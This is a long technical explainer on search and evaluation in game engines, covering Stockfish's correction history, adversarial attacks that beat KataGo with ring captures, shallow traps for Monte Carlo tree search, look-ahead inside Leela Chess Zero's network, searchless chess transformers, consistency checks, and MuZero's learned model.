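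Correction history made Stockfish slightly stronger. A change to Stockfish normally has to pass two matches against the previous version, one with short thinking times and one with longer times. In the short test of 128,672 games, the version with correction history won 32,757 and lost 32,299. In the longer test of 97,422 games, it won 24,626 and lost 24,178. These results correspond to gains of about 1.2 and 1.6 rating points. Both estimates are probably slightly too high, because each test stops as soon as the evidence in favour of the change is strong enough.

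Programmers have since refined the method. Stockfish now keeps several correction tables, which cover other features of the position as well as the pawns. In January 2025 a programmer removed the table for major pieces and slightly increased the weight of the others. The simpler version passed both tests for not being weaker, according to Next Chess Move's *Dev Builds » 20250126-2141* (2025). In October 2025 Stockfish began to treat positive and negative errors differently, as described in Next Chess Move's *Dev Builds » 20251005-0725* (2025). This change gained about one rating point in each of two tests, which together took more than 400,000 games.

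A larger gain came in December 2025, when Stockfish began to share the tables between threads, the parallel searches it runs on different processor cores. Until then, each thread learned its own corrections. The results in Next Chess Move's *Dev Builds » 20251223-2042* (2025) correspond to gains of about 2 to 4 rating points with 8 threads, 5 with 64 and 11 with 256. The tests used different thinking times, so the number of threads may not explain the whole increase, but more threads do fill a shared table faster.

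Stockfish also uses the corrections as a rough estimate of the error in an evaluation, which ordinary evaluation functions don't provide. In futility pruning, the engine skips the rest of a line if the static evaluation is already so good for the side to move that the opponent would almost certainly avoid the position. The evaluation has to exceed the required score by a certain margin. Since January 2025 this margin has depended partly on the correction history, and it is wider where past corrections were large. Next Chess Move's *Dev Builds » 20250105-2346* (2025) reports a test of 545,504 games in which the new version won 1,072 more games than it lost, a gain of about 0.7 rating points.

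## Go programs whose learned evaluation missed a refutation

A chess program can usually search until the captures stop and then count the pieces, but Go has no such stopping point. Black and White take turns placing stones on the points of a 19×19 grid, and Black goes first. Stones of one colour that touch along the lines form a group, and the empty points next to a group are its liberties. A player who fills the last liberty of an enemy group captures it and removes it from the board. Whoever controls more of the board at the end wins.

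A group can be impossible to save long before the opponent fills its last liberty. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (Wang, Gleave and colleagues, 2022) describes a game in which a large white group could no longer escape after move 189, but Black took nearly 40 more moves to capture it. If a search stops anywhere in between, all the white stones are still on the board, and the evaluation function has to recognize that they are lost.

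The ladder is a simpler case that beginners soon meet. The attacker leaves a group with one liberty. The defender adds a stone, which gives the group two liberties, and the attacker takes one away. This repeats diagonally across the board, often for dozens of moves. The group dies if it runs into the edge of the board or enemy stones, but it escapes if it reaches a friendly stone, usually leaving the attacker's stones badly weakened. One stone on the far side of the board can therefore decide a fight that is just starting.

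A ladder has few branches, so following it requires a deep search but little computation. Wang and colleagues report that Go programs misjudge ladders even when they search thousands of positions per move. KataGo, an open-source program that David Wu published in 2019, avoids the problem by giving its neural network the results of a hand-written ladder routine as input. Programmers can add such routines only for weaknesses they already know about.

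Wang and colleagues also built a position by hand in which Black wins by following a simple rule. Whenever White plays between two black groups, Black connects them, and otherwise Black connects any two groups. Once all the groups are connected, they surround a large white group and can capture it. KataGo, playing both sides, lost 40% of the games as Black, probably because Black has to follow the rule without a mistake until the capture.

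### AlphaGo's game 4 against Lee Sedol

AlphaGo won the first three games of its March 2016 match against Lee Sedol. In the fourth it had Black, and Lee played move 78 as a wedge near the centre of the board, placing a stone between black stones. Demis Hassabis, who led DeepMind, posted on Twitter that AlphaGo went wrong with its reply, move 79. WGBH's *After three losses master go player scores a win against computer* (2016) reproduces his posts, which put the value network's output at around 70% at move 79 and say that it "dived" on move 87. AlphaGo had therefore played four moves, from 79 to 85, on a mistaken estimate. It never recovered, and it resigned. *AlphaGo's ultimate challenge* (Hassabis, 2016) records this as AlphaGo's only loss in the match, which it won 4–1.

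The 70% estimate may have been reasonable. If move 79 was the mistake, AlphaGo had a better reply to Lee's wedge and may have been ahead when he played it. The clearer error is that the estimate stayed high after move 79.

DeepMind's statement after the match, which History of Information reproduces, put the chance of a human playing move 78 at 1 in 10,000. Such probabilities matter because programs of this type use them to guide the search. Besides a value, the neural network gives every move a probability, called its policy. Wang and colleagues give the selection rule in roughly this form, here from the point of view of the side to move:

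$$\bar V(c) + \alpha\,P(c)\,\frac{\sqrt{N-1}}{1+n_c}$$

Here V̄(c) is the average value found below move c, P(c) is the move's policy probability, N is the number of visits to the current position, n_c is the number of visits to c, and α is a constant.

With α = 1 and 10,001 visits to a position, an untried move with a probability of 1 in 10,000 gets a bonus of 0.0001 × 100 = 0.01. A move with a probability of 30% gets the same bonus after 2,999 visits. If the two moves otherwise look equally good, the search will visit the likely one about 3,000 times before it tries the unlikely one.

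In the forum thread *Sedol's wedge in game 4 against AlphaGo*, Uberdude, a strong amateur, reasoned that AlphaGo had examined few continuations with the wedge before Lee played it, so it would have had little earlier analysis to reuse. This could explain why AlphaGo was unprepared for the move, but it is not enough to explain the next eight moves, when the stone was already on the board. The search may have neglected another unlikely move further on, or the value network may have misjudged the resulting positions. Hassabis's posts don't give enough information to tell which.

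### How an average hides a refutation

The averages in Monte Carlo tree search (MCTS) are slow to reflect a single strong reply, and the delay grows with the number of visits a move has already had. Suppose move A has an average winning chance of 0.70 after 1,000 visits, and move B has an average of 0.60. The search then finds a reply that reduces A's winning chance to 0.10, and every later visit to A goes to that reply. After 100 more visits, A's average is (700 + 10)/1,100 = 0.645, which is still higher than B's. It takes 200 visits to bring A down to B's level. If A had started with 100,000 visits, it would take 20,000. Minimax would give A a value of 0.10 as soon as it had searched the reply.

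The search also has to find the refutation. Suppose the opponent can win only by playing three exact moves in a row, each from a choice of ten, and the program evaluates every other line at 0.70 for itself. If the search tries the opponent's moves equally often, only one line in 1,000 ends in the loss, and the average is 0.6993, whereas minimax examines all the lines and returns 0. The opponent's first correct move has almost the same average value as the nine wrong ones, so the difference does very little to make the selection rule visit it more often.

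### Shallow traps in chess

In *On Adversarial Search Spaces and Sampling-Based Planning*, Ramanujan, Sabharwal and Selman (2010) studied how often such refutations occur in chess and whether MCTS finds them. They call the position after a player's bad move a level-k trap if the opponent can force a win within k plies. (Their formal definition counts only the winner's moves, but their experiments count plies.) A minimax search of k + 1 plies from the position before the mistake always detects the trap.

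Researchers looked for traps in 200 grandmaster games and in 200 games in which a third of the moves were random and the rest were chosen using the evaluation function of GNU Chess, a free chess program. In the partly random games, the player to move could fall into a trap of level 7 or less in about 7% to 10% of positions 31 plies into the game. At 47 plies, up to 15% of positions contained a shallow trap, and even in grandmaster games about 12% did. A program that overlooked these traps would therefore have several chances to lose in almost every game.

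The researchers then let UCT, the standard form of MCTS, search as many positions as minimax needed to detect the trap. Values run from −1 for a certain loss to +1 for a certain win, so the correct value of every trap move is −1.

| Trap level | UCT's value for its own best move | UCT's value for minimax's best move | UCT's value for the trap move |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | −0.083 | −0.092 | −0.250 |
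| 3 | +0.020 | +0.013 | −0.012 |
| 5 | −0.056 | −0.063 | −0.066 |
| 7 | +0.011 | +0.009 | +0.004 |

UCT ranked the trap move below the other two each time, so it wouldn't necessarily have played it. But in the level-5 position, its estimates for a sound move and a forced loss differed by only 0.01. Each row comes from a single position, so the exact figures matter less than how close together they are.

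Ramanujan and colleagues tested whether UCT had visited the trap move too rarely. They started the search from the trap position itself and let it examine up to ten times as many positions as minimax needed. The value quickly fell to −1 at level 3 but stayed above −0.15 at level 5. UCT found the level-7 win in some runs after about five times the work of minimax, but failed in others.

UCT searched far past the depth of the refutation along lines that seemed promising, but it examined too few of the alternatives close to the root. In the level-5 trap, it spent nearly 70% of its time on positions more than five plies ahead. In the level-7 trap, it spent nearly 95% of its time beyond the seventh ply, at depths of up to 20.

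Ramanujan and colleagues thought this helped explain why MCTS did well in Go, where they considered such traps very unlikely. Territory across the whole board decides a game of Go, and no single capture ends it the way checkmate ends a game of chess. But capturing a large enough group decides the game just as surely, and an opponent can learn to do this.

### An opponent trained to beat KataGo

KataGo learned by playing against itself, and its value network predicts who will win such a game. Visits measure how much it searches for each move and roughly equal the number of positions it adds to the search tree. Wang and colleagues estimate that without search, the 2022 network plays like a weak professional, and that with more than about 128 visits, it plays better than any human.

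Researchers trained a second network to beat a frozen copy of KataGo. This attacker could run KataGo's network on any position but had no access to its weights. It learned only from its own moves because the aim was to exploit KataGo, not imitate it.

The first attacker was trained with 0.13% of the computation used to train KataGo. It won 99.9% of its games against KataGo playing without search by getting it to pass too early. A game ends when both players pass in succession, and under the computer rules used, a player doesn't score territory that still contains uncaptured enemy stones. Just before KataGo passed, its value network estimated its chance of winning at more than 99.5%. In 247 of 250 games, the attacker then passed too and won.

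A little search stopped this attack. The attacker's win rate fell to 15% when KataGo used eight visits per move, and the attack failed at 32 visits. The loss is only two plies away, and after the second pass the search gets the exact result from the rules instead of relying on the value network.

Wang and colleagues then prevented KataGo from passing early and trained a new attacker, using about 14% of KataGo's training computation. This one also beats the unmodified program:

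| KataGo's visits per move | Games | Attacker's win rate |
| --- | --- | --- |
| No search | 1,000 | 100% |
| 4,096 | 1,000 | 97.3% |
| 1 million | 50 | 82% |
| 10 million | 50 | 72% |

With only 50 games, each of the last two rates is uncertain by more than ten percentage points either way. At ten million visits, KataGo takes over an hour per move on high-end consumer hardware.

The attacker is a poor Go player. It ranked at about novice level on a public Go server and lost to one of the researchers, who is a novice. Its wins against KataGo depend on a single plan. In a typical game, it set up a small group that looked dead around move 20, and KataGo surrounded the group with a ring of stones. The attacker then gradually surrounded the ring. Until move 189, KataGo could have saved the ring with a move that even someone who had played for a few months might find, but it played elsewhere and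 lost the ring.

For most of such a game, KataGo estimates its winning chance at above 99%. The estimate often collapses only one move before the capture, when nothing can save the ring. In some games it first swings wildly.

### Value network or search depth

The network is clearly part of the problem. Wang and colleagues took a position from a real game and broke the ring by changing the colour of one stone. This affects the score by at most one point and doesn't change the best moves or which groups are alive. Yet many versions of KataGo's network evaluate the two positions very differently.

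Wu suggested that information travels around the ring inside the network, which has no way to detect when it has returned to its starting point. The network would then count the same liberties several times and rate the ring as very safe. This is a hypothesis, but it is consistent with the network overestimating the ring's safety.

KataGo might win more often with more visits only because it forms fewer rings or because the attacker predicts its moves less accurately, so the win rates alone don't show how well a deeper search corrects the network. A Go expert among the researchers therefore chose ten positions from games that an earlier version of the attacker had won against KataGo with 1,600 visits. Each position was KataGo's last chance to win. KataGo ranked a correct move first in two of the positions with 5,000 visits, in five with 50,000 and in eight with 500,000.

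But the final version of the attacker, which had trained against KataGo with up to 131,072 visits, learned to win in ways that take longer to detect. In 25 of its wins against KataGo with ten million visits, the capture came on average 8.4 moves after the last chance to prevent it, compared with 6.4 moves in 25 games against weaker searches. Wang and colleagues also gave KataGo a billion visits in five positions from games it had lost with a million, and it still chose a losing move in all five.

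In Berliner's chess examples, the program itself pushes a loss beyond its search depth, whereas here the opponent seeks out positions in which the search will not find the loss in time. A search with a billion visits should be able to reach a capture eight moves away, so depth is unlikely to be the limit. The more likely problem is that the same network supplies both the policy and the leaf values. It does little to direct the search toward the attack, and most leaves before the capture contain the same error, so averaging their values can't cancel it.

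The attacker is also a planner, and its model of KataGo is inaccurate because it predicts KataGo's replies from the policy alone, as if KataGo didn't search. It lost nine of 50 games against KataGo with a million visits, and in five of those losses it had trapped the ring and then let it escape. When Wang and colleagues had the attacker simulate some search by KataGo in those five positions, it found the winning move in all of them. Ten simulated visits were enough in two positions, while the hardest needed 100,000. Giving the attacker more than its usual 600 visits without improving its predictions did not help.

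Other Go programs share the weakness. The attacker won 6.1% of its games against Leela Zero and 3.5% against ELF OpenGo, two superhuman programs it had never trained against. The researchers' Go expert learned the plan from the game records and won 14 of 15 games against a KataGo bot on a public server. He even won after giving the bot nine extra stones at the start, an advantage with which a human professional would almost never lose.

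### Retraining KataGo

From December 2022, Wu started 0.08% of KataGo's training games from positions with rings. He added many of these positions by hand so that the network would train on the same ring with different numbers of liberties. By May 2023, the original attacker was winning only 5.9% of its games against KataGo without search and none of 50 against KataGo with 32 visits.

Wang and colleagues then trained the attacker further, using about 50% more computation. The attacker won 47% of its games against the retrained KataGo at 4,096 visits and 17.5% at 100,000, still by capturing rings. It had also become more specialised, and its win rate against the old network at 4,096 visits dropped from 97% to 56%.

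Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested whether more thorough defences would hold. The first was Wu's continued retraining of KataGo on more positions. The researchers trained new attackers against the network that was KataGo's strongest at the end of 2023, and Wu added examples of these attacks to the training in February 2024. Another new attacker then beat the May 2024 network with a larger, oblong ring.

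One of the successful attacks used the rule against repeating a board position instead of a ring. KataGo plays a stone that lets the attacker capture two stones, for no apparent benefit. KataGo would then need to recapture one stone, but it can't because that would repeat an earlier position. As a result, a dead group of the attacker's comes back to life. KataGo's network receives the forbidden moves as input, so it had the information to avoid this.

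For the second defence, Tseng and colleagues trained KataGo and the attacker in turn for nine rounds. In each round, KataGo played 18% of its training games against the latest attacker and the rest against itself. It soon won more than 95% of games against that attacker at 256 visits. The next attacker usually found another way to win, with a ring of a different size, in a different place or around different stones. Human players find these variations about equally easy to handle.

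The researchers also trained a new attacker against the final defended program. It started from an early network that did not yet use rings, and it had never trained against the intermediate versions of KataGo. It still learned a ring attack, using less than 5% of the computation used to train the defended program.

| Defended program | Attack | KataGo's visits | Attacker's win rate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
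| KataGo, May 2023 | Ring | 4,096 | 47% |
| KataGo, May 2023 | Ring | 100,000 | 17.5% |
| KataGo, December 2023 | Two-stone gift | 512 | 91% |
| KataGo, December 2023 | Ring | 4,096 | 65% |
| KataGo, May 2024 | Larger ring | 65,536 | 56% |
| After nine rounds | Ring, last attacker in the series | 65,536 | 42% |
| After nine rounds | Ring, fresh attacker | 512 | 81% |

More search by KataGo made the two-stone gift and the fresh attacker's ring less effective, but the larger ring still won more than half its games at 65,536 visits. The defences helped somewhat, since no attacker in the table matches the original attacker's 97% win rate at 4,096 visits. But every attack took far less computation than the program it beat, and the last attacker in the nine-round series took 26% as much.

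The third defence used a different type of network. KataGo's convolutional network combines information from neighbouring points in each layer, so a signal has to travel around a ring step by step. Tseng and colleagues trained a Go program with a vision transformer, which lets distant points exchange information directly. It reached professional level, but ring attacks beat it too. Convolution is therefore not the only cause, if it is a cause at all. The result also counts against Wu's explanation if that explanation depends on signals spreading from neighbour to neighbour.

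Tseng and colleagues suspect that self-play is the cause instead. Rings are very uncommon in normal games, and a program that plays only against itself may never learn to attack one. It can then settle on a way of judging groups that works in nearly all of those games. Rarity can't be the whole explanation, though, because the network saw many rings over nine rounds of training and still learned to defend only the ones it had met.

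## Chess networks that evaluate without a search tree

A value network evaluates a leaf in a single pass, without examining any later position. KataGo's Go network plays like a weak professional even without search, so one pass can replace a good deal of searching. A chess network might do this purely by recognising patterns, such as a knight fork that usually wins a piece, or its layers might calculate some of the coming moves, which would give it a short planning horizon of its own. Several research groups have looked for such calculation in chess networks.

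### Later moves inside Leela Chess Zero

Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024), in *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, studied Leela Chess Zero, an open-source program that normally combines a neural network with MCTS. They switched off the search and examined only the network's policy, its move probabilities. The network is a 15-layer transformer. It keeps a list of numbers, called activations, for each of the 64 squares and updates them in every layer. Researchers can therefore examine what the network stores for a particular square.

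They started with 900,000 puzzles from Lichess, a free chess site. Each has one winning first move and a recorded best line. They discarded any puzzle in which a much smaller network gave one of the solver's moves a probability above 10%, to exclude puzzles that simple patterns would solve. Of the rest, they kept only those in which Leela gave each of the solver's moves at least 50%. The small network also had to give the opponent's reply at least 50%, so that the line was almost forced. About 22,500 puzzles remained.

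In one of them, White moves a knight to g6, Black has to take it with a pawn, and White's rook gives mate on h4. If the network calculates this line, information about h4 should affect how strongly it prefers the knight move.

Jenner and colleagues tested this with activation patching. They ran Leela on a puzzle and then on a copy with one small change, such as an extra pawn, that spoiled the solution. They picked changes that had a large effect on Leela's output but hardly any on the small network's. Then they reran the original puzzle, replacing one square's activations in one layer with those from the altered copy. If the correct move became much less likely, Leela had been using information stored on that square.

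In layer 10, overwriting the square where the third ply ends (h4 in the example) lowered the log odds of the correct move by an average of 1.88, enough to reduce a probability of 50% to 13%. Overwriting the most sensitive of the other squares in each puzzle, excluding the altered square and the first move's destination, lowered the log odds by only 0.55, enough to reduce 50% to 37%.

The transformer passes information between squares through components called attention heads. One head in layer 12 often passed information from the third ply's destination square back to the first ply's. Setting this one connection, out of about 1.5 million, to zero lowered the log odds by more than 1.5 in over 10% of the puzzles.

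A probe, a small classifier trained to read a particular fact from a network's activations, identified the third ply with 92% accuracy when given the first move. The same kind of probe reached only 15% on a copy of the network with random weights, so the information came mostly from Leela's training. Probe accuracy alone doesn't show that the network uses this information, but the patching results do.

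This evidence covers a narrow set of positions. The filters selected difficult tactical puzzles with nearly forced replies, which make the later moves unusually predictable. In 83% of the selected puzzles, the opponent's reply lands on the square the first move went to, usually to capture a sacrificed piece, compared with 47% of the original puzzles. The effects were weaker when the two squares differed. Jenner and colleagues followed only one line per puzzle, so they did not test whether the network compares several lines, as a search does.

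### Up to seven plies ahead

*Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (Cruz, 2025) extended the analysis to the fifth and seventh plies. The probe became less accurate with each later move by the solver. At the seventh ply, its accuracy was low but still higher than that of a probe on a random network. Cruz concludes that the seventh ply is close to the limit of the network's look-ahead.

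The reach of the network's lookahead depends on the kind of position. Cruz grouped puzzles by which moves go to the same square. The fifth ply had a strong effect when the opponent's second reply captured on the square the solver had just moved to and the solver then played elsewhere. It had almost no effect when the solver's last move recaptured on the square of the opponent's reply. Some attention heads also behaved differently in puzzles that end in checkmate.

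The network can keep track of more than one line. In 609 puzzles with two first moves that were about equally good, Cruz overwrote the activations for the third ply of one line. This often made the network more likely to choose the first move of the other line, as expected if it compares the two lines.

Following one or two forced lines for seven plies covers far less than a seven-ply search. At 35 moves per position, there are about 64 billion seven-ply sequences, and a full minimax search accounts for all of them, even though pruning lets it skip most. In the patching experiments, the opponent's moves also had no significant direct effect when they went to squares not shared with other moves, although probes could partly read them. Cruz leaves open whether the network plans or matches sophisticated patterns. Either way, these experiments give no reason to expect it to detect a quiet refutation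 seven plies away.

### Solutions that the final layer overrides

Jenner and colleagues had left out the puzzles that Leela failed. Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025) examined these puzzles in *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* using the logit lens. This method sends an earlier layer's activations straight to the output, skipping the later layers, and so gives a preferred move for every layer.

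In many of the failed puzzles, an earlier layer ranked the correct move first and a later layer replaced it. Sandmann and colleagues collected 8,648 of these "forgotten puzzles", keeping only those in which the network found the rest of the solution once the first move was played. About 46% of the solutions end in checkmate, and roughly half of those are mates in two. Most of the solutions involve a sacrifice, which the network usually replaced with a quiet move.

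Patching and probing showed similar but smaller effects than in the solved puzzles, so the look-ahead itself seems to work. The researchers suspected that a learned preference for safe play overrode it. To test this, they shifted the activations in layer 13 so that the network gave less weight to the opponent's threats. The network then solved 71.7% of the forgotten puzzles. In a general set of 10,000 puzzles, the network with this change newly solved 519 but failed 129 that it had previously solved.

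The preference for safety is useful in most positions. When Sandmann and colleagues let each layer play complete games, the second-to-last layer was rated 1670 and the full network 2268. The training method does not explain the failures either. Leela's policy learns to match the share of visits that MCTS gives each move, and when the researchers ran MCTS on the forgotten puzzles, it gave the correct move 93.1% of the visits on average. Such positions probably never came up in training.

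Leela's network also outputs a value, and in 97% of the forgotten puzzles it rated the position after the correct move above the one after the policy's move. Even a one-ply search using these values would therefore have ranked the two moves correctly. Leela's full search finds the solutions if it runs long enough, but it takes longer than it would with the second-to-last layer's policy, because the final policy directs fewer visits to the right move.

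### Learning chess from Stockfish's evaluations

A network can also play by scoring every legal move and choosing the highest, with no search beyond that. Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues (2024), in *Grandmaster-Level Chess Without Search*, trained such a network at DeepMind. They took 10 million games from Lichess and had Stockfish 16 evaluate every legal move in every position for 0.05 seconds. This produced about 15 billion evaluations. They converted each one to a win percentage with the formula

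$$\text{win\%} = \frac{100}{1+e^{-0.00368208\,c}}$$

where c is the evaluation in hundredths of a pawn. An advantage of nine pawns, about a queen, becomes 96.5%. The researchers divided the range from 0% to 100% into 128 equal bins and trained a transformer with 270 million parameters to predict the right bin.

They compared it with AlphaZero, DeepMind's earlier self-taught program, and with Stockfish:

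| Player | Puzzles solved | Tournament rating |
| --- | --- | --- |
| AlphaZero's policy network alone | 61.0% | 1620 |
| AlphaZero's value network alone | 82.1% | 1853 |
| Ruoss and colleagues' network | 93.5% | 2299 |
| AlphaZero with 400 rounds of MCTS | 95.8% | 2502 |
| Stockfish 16, 0.05 seconds per legal move | 99.1% | 2706 |

Puzzle accuracy depended on the number of layers. In smaller networks with equal numbers of parameters, it was 54.7% with two layers, lower with four, 79.5% with eight, 81.3% with 16 and 79.5% with 32. Ruoss and colleagues note that a deeper network has more room for step-by-step calculation. The overall gain is consistent with that idea, but it doesn't show that the network calculates moves.

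The network reached a rating of 2895 against humans in fast games on Lichess, the basis for "grandmaster-level" in the paper's title. Against other programs on the site, it reached only 2299. Ruoss and colleagues suggest that the two groups' ratings may not be comparable, that programs punish occasional tactical mistakes more severely, and that humans resign lost positions while programs play on. In *Beyond Search-Imitation*, Miłosz, Duch and Grabowski (2026) consider "grandmaster" too strong for any of these networks because nobody has tested them at classical time controls. The conference version of Ruoss and colleagues' paper is more modestly titled *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers*.

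### When every move wins

The network's most instructive failure occurs in positions it has already won. When Stockfish finds a forced mate, it reports the number of moves to mate instead of an evaluation in pawns. Ruoss and colleagues labelled all such moves 100%, whether the mate took two moves or twenty. Any advantage above about 13 pawns also falls into the top bin. The network therefore learned to give many winning moves almost the same score, so its choice between them depended on tiny differences in its output.

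In one game, a smaller version of the network could have forced mate in three moves with one knight check. It chose a different knight check that forced mate in five. That move still wins, but the network has no record of its earlier moves, so on the next turn it may start a different plan.

If half of the winning moves bring mate one move closer and the other half put it one move further away, a player who chooses among them at random makes no progress on average. The game gets longer, and each extra move is another chance to make a mistake. If the network makes a serious mistake on 1% of its moves, it has a 39% chance of making at least one in 50 extra moves. Ruoss and colleagues report that the network sometimes drew or even lost games it had been winning.

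The labels were correct for Stockfish, which would have gone on to give mate, but too high for a network that might not. Rybka had a similar problem in the endgame of king and rook against king, but its search could find a mate that was close enough, while Ruoss and colleagues' network had only its scores for choosing moves.

Labels that recorded the distance to mate would have preserved the missing information, as would a discount factor. With γ = 0.99 per ply, a win after five plies is worth 0.951 and a win after nine is worth 0.914, so the faster mate scores higher. But a certain win after 119 plies would be worth only 0.30, so the program might prefer a risky attack to it.

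Ruoss and colleagues used a different workaround. If the network gives each of its top five moves more than a 99% chance of winning, the program checks this with Stockfish and, if Stockfish agrees, plays whichever of the five Stockfish ranks highest. This solves the problem by bringing back search, so the Lichess ratings do not measure the network entirely on its own.

The network can't recognise a draw by repetition either, because it receives only the current position. As a partial fix, the researchers set a move's score to 50% if it would repeat the position for the third time. This prevents the final repetition, but the network still can't predict a forced one.

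### Later networks without search

Leela's developers have since released a stronger network, Chessformer, which also learned by imitating the results of MCTS. Miłosz and colleagues trained it further through games against itself without search. Over about 2,000 training steps, its success rate rose from 93.9% to 94.9% on 100,000 puzzles and from 77% to 81% on mates in four. Its playing strength stayed the same or rose slightly.

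Further training can easily reduce a network's look-ahead. In one comparison, self-play without a safeguard made the network better at short mates but much worse at long ones. Its probability of playing out a complete mate in five fell to 7% of the original value. The network had concentrated on a few moves and couldn't learn from those it had stopped trying.

The safeguard was a penalty for dropping moves that the original network considered promising:

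$$\sum_a \pi_0(a)\,\ln\frac{\pi_0(a)}{\pi(a)}$$

Here π₀(a) is the original network's probability for move a, and π(a) is the new network's. If the original gave a sacrifice a probability of 10% and the new network gives it 0.1%, that move alone adds 0.1 × ln 100 = 0.46 to the penalty. With this penalty, the new network was more likely than the original to play out mates of every length tested.

The newly solved puzzles were ones in which the original network had already ranked the correct move second, as it had in 71% of the puzzles it failed. Further training solved none of the puzzles in which the original network had given the correct move a probability below about 5%.

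Another version, trained only on puzzles, made the largest tactical gains in the study but lost roughly 260 rating points in full games. A high puzzle score is therefore a poor guide to how well a network evaluates ordinary positions.

### Finding errors without knowing the right answer

Puzzles have known solutions, but most positions don't, and no human can reliably correct a superhuman engine. Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr (2023), in *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks*, look instead for evaluations that can't all be right. If certain positions are related in a way P, the rules of chess may require their true values to be related in a way Q. An evaluation function f is consistent if

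$$P(x_1,\ldots,x_n) \Rightarrow Q(f(x_1),\ldots,f(x_n))$$

A single violation proves that at least one of the evaluations is wrong, though not which one.

The most general check compares the engine's evaluations before and after its recommended move. They should be about the same, because making the best move doesn't change the expected result under best play. Another check does this for positions with only one legal move. A third swaps the colours, so that White gets Black's position and Black gets White's. The last rotates or reflects positions without pawns or castling rights, where direction makes no difference.

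Fluri and colleagues applied these checks to the complete Leela engine, searching 400 positions per evaluation. Evaluations run from −1 for a loss to +1 for a win. The table shows how often two evaluations that should match differed by more than a given amount.

| Check | Positions tested | More than 0.1 | More than 0.25 | More than 0.5 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Recommended move | 400,000 | 2.6% | 0.2% | 0.03% |
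| Only legal move | 400,000 | 0.4% | 0.05% | 0.01% |
| Colours swapped | 400,000 | 0.07% | 0.01% | below 0.01% |
| Board rotated or reflected | 200,000 | 6.1% | 0.6% | 0.09% |

A rate of 0.03% amounts to about 120 positions. In one of them, from a master-level game, Leela gave Black a 68% chance of winning and recommended a rook move. After that move, it gave Black a 0% chance, because White could attack the king and checkmate. Small differences between the two evaluations are less worrying, since the second search starts one ply further into the game and evaluations change with search depth.

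The rates for the four checks aren't directly comparable. For rotated and reflected boards, the researchers generated artificial positions and took the largest difference among seven versions of each, which gives an error more chances to show up. Swapping the colours is probably an easy test for Leela. The network that Jenner and colleagues studied always receives the board from the side of the player to move, so a position and its colour-swapped copy give it the same input.

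More search made Leela more consistent, but slowly. Searching eight times as many positions per evaluation cut the number of violations by a factor of 3 to 6.6, depending on the check and the size of the difference. The decline was close to a straight line on a logarithmic scale, so each doubling removed about 31% to 47% of the remaining violations. If that trend continued, a hundredfold reduction would require between 160 and 6,000 times as much search.

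Random sampling also misses many of the worst errors. Fluri and colleagues searched for rotated and reflected boards that Leela misjudged, using a genetic algorithm that repeatedly modifies the most inconsistent positions found so far. With 1,600 positions per evaluation, Leela's values for the original and transformed boards differed by more than 0.75 in 0.01% of random positions and 0.08% to 0.2% of those the algorithm generated. Stockfish also had violations in all four kinds of consistency check.

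An engine can pass all these checks and still be wrong. A function that scores every position as a draw would pass them all. The recommended-move check would also miss the drifting in Ruoss and colleagues' network, because the score stays near 100% after each aimless move. The check also fails when an engine makes the same mistake before and after its move. In KataGo's losses to the ring attack, comparing one evaluation with the next would usually have revealed nothing until the ring was almost captured.

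## MuZero: planning with a model trained for only a few steps ahead

Unlike chess and Go engines, MuZero, a DeepMind program, has to learn what its actions lead to, so its estimates can contain model error as well as leaf error. Schrittwieser, Antonoglou and colleagues (2019), in *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model*, trained it on Go, chess, shogi (Japanese chess) and 57 Atari 2600 video games. It matched AlphaZero at the three board games without being given their rules, and set new records for the mean and median Atari score.

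### Three networks and a hidden state

MuZero consists of three neural networks, which it trains together:

- The representation network turns recent observations, such as the last 32 screen images of an Atari game, into an array of numbers called a hidden state.
- The dynamics network takes a hidden state and an action, and returns a predicted reward and the next hidden state.
- The prediction network takes a hidden state and returns a policy and a value.

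MuZero plans with Monte Carlo tree search (MCTS), but its tree contains hidden states instead of board positions. To examine a line of three actions, it applies the representation network once and the dynamics network three times, then evaluates the leaf with the prediction network. It receives no new observations during the search. It rules out illegal moves only at the root, so deeper in the tree it can place a stone on an occupied point or continue after the game has ended.

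To train the networks, MuZero takes a stretch of a game it has played and starts from a single observation. It feeds the actions it actually took through the dynamics network for K steps and compares the predictions at each step with what happened. This is called unrolling the model. The loss is

$$\sum_{k=0}^{K}\left[\ell^r(u_{t+k}, r_t^k) + \ell^v(z_{t+k}, v_t^k) + \ell^p(\pi_{t+k}, p_t^k)\right] + c\,\lVert\theta\rVert^2$$

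Here r, v and p are the reward, value and policy predicted k steps after the observation at time t. Their targets are the real reward u, a value target z and the share π of search visits that each action received. The last term discourages large network weights θ.

In board games, the value target z is the final result. In Atari, it is the sum of the next ten real rewards and the search's value estimate ten steps later. With a discount factor of 0.997, that estimate keeps 97% of its weight, so nearly all of any error in it carries into the target.

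Schrittwieser and colleagues used K = 5 throughout, but the search goes deeper than five steps. In *Demystifying MuZero Planning* (2024), Guei, Ju and colleagues trained smaller versions of MuZero, also with K = 5. In Go on a 9×9 board, the search tree had an average depth of about 15 with 400 simulations (rounds of MCTS) and about 30 with more than 10,000. To reach those depths, the search applies the dynamics network 15 or 30 times in a row, although training applied it at most five times in a row.

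Training the model for only a few steps ahead did surprisingly little harm in Go. Schrittwieser and colleagues trained MuZero with searches of about 0.1 seconds per move, then let it search for up to ten seconds. It improved as much as AlphaZero did with a perfect model. In Atari, where MuZero trained with 50 simulations, scores rose slightly up to about 100 simulations and then levelled off. Schrittwieser and colleagues suspected that the Atari models were less accurate.

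### Value equivalence

The loss doesn't compare hidden states with real positions, so the model can leave out anything that doesn't affect rewards, values or policies, such as the colour of the background. It can also give two different positions the same hidden state if both lead to the same rewards, values and policies.

Researchers judge such a model by the values it yields rather than by the states it predicts. For a set of policies Π and a set of value functions 𝒱, a model is value-equivalent to the real environment if

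$$\mathbb{E}_{\text{model}}[r+\gamma v(s')] = \mathbb{E}_{\text{real}}[r+\gamma v(s')]$$

in every state, for every policy in Π and every value function v in 𝒱. Here r is the next reward and s′ the next state. As *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) explains, fewer models qualify as the two sets grow, until only the true one is left. A small model can therefore be good enough for a few policies and wrong for the rest.

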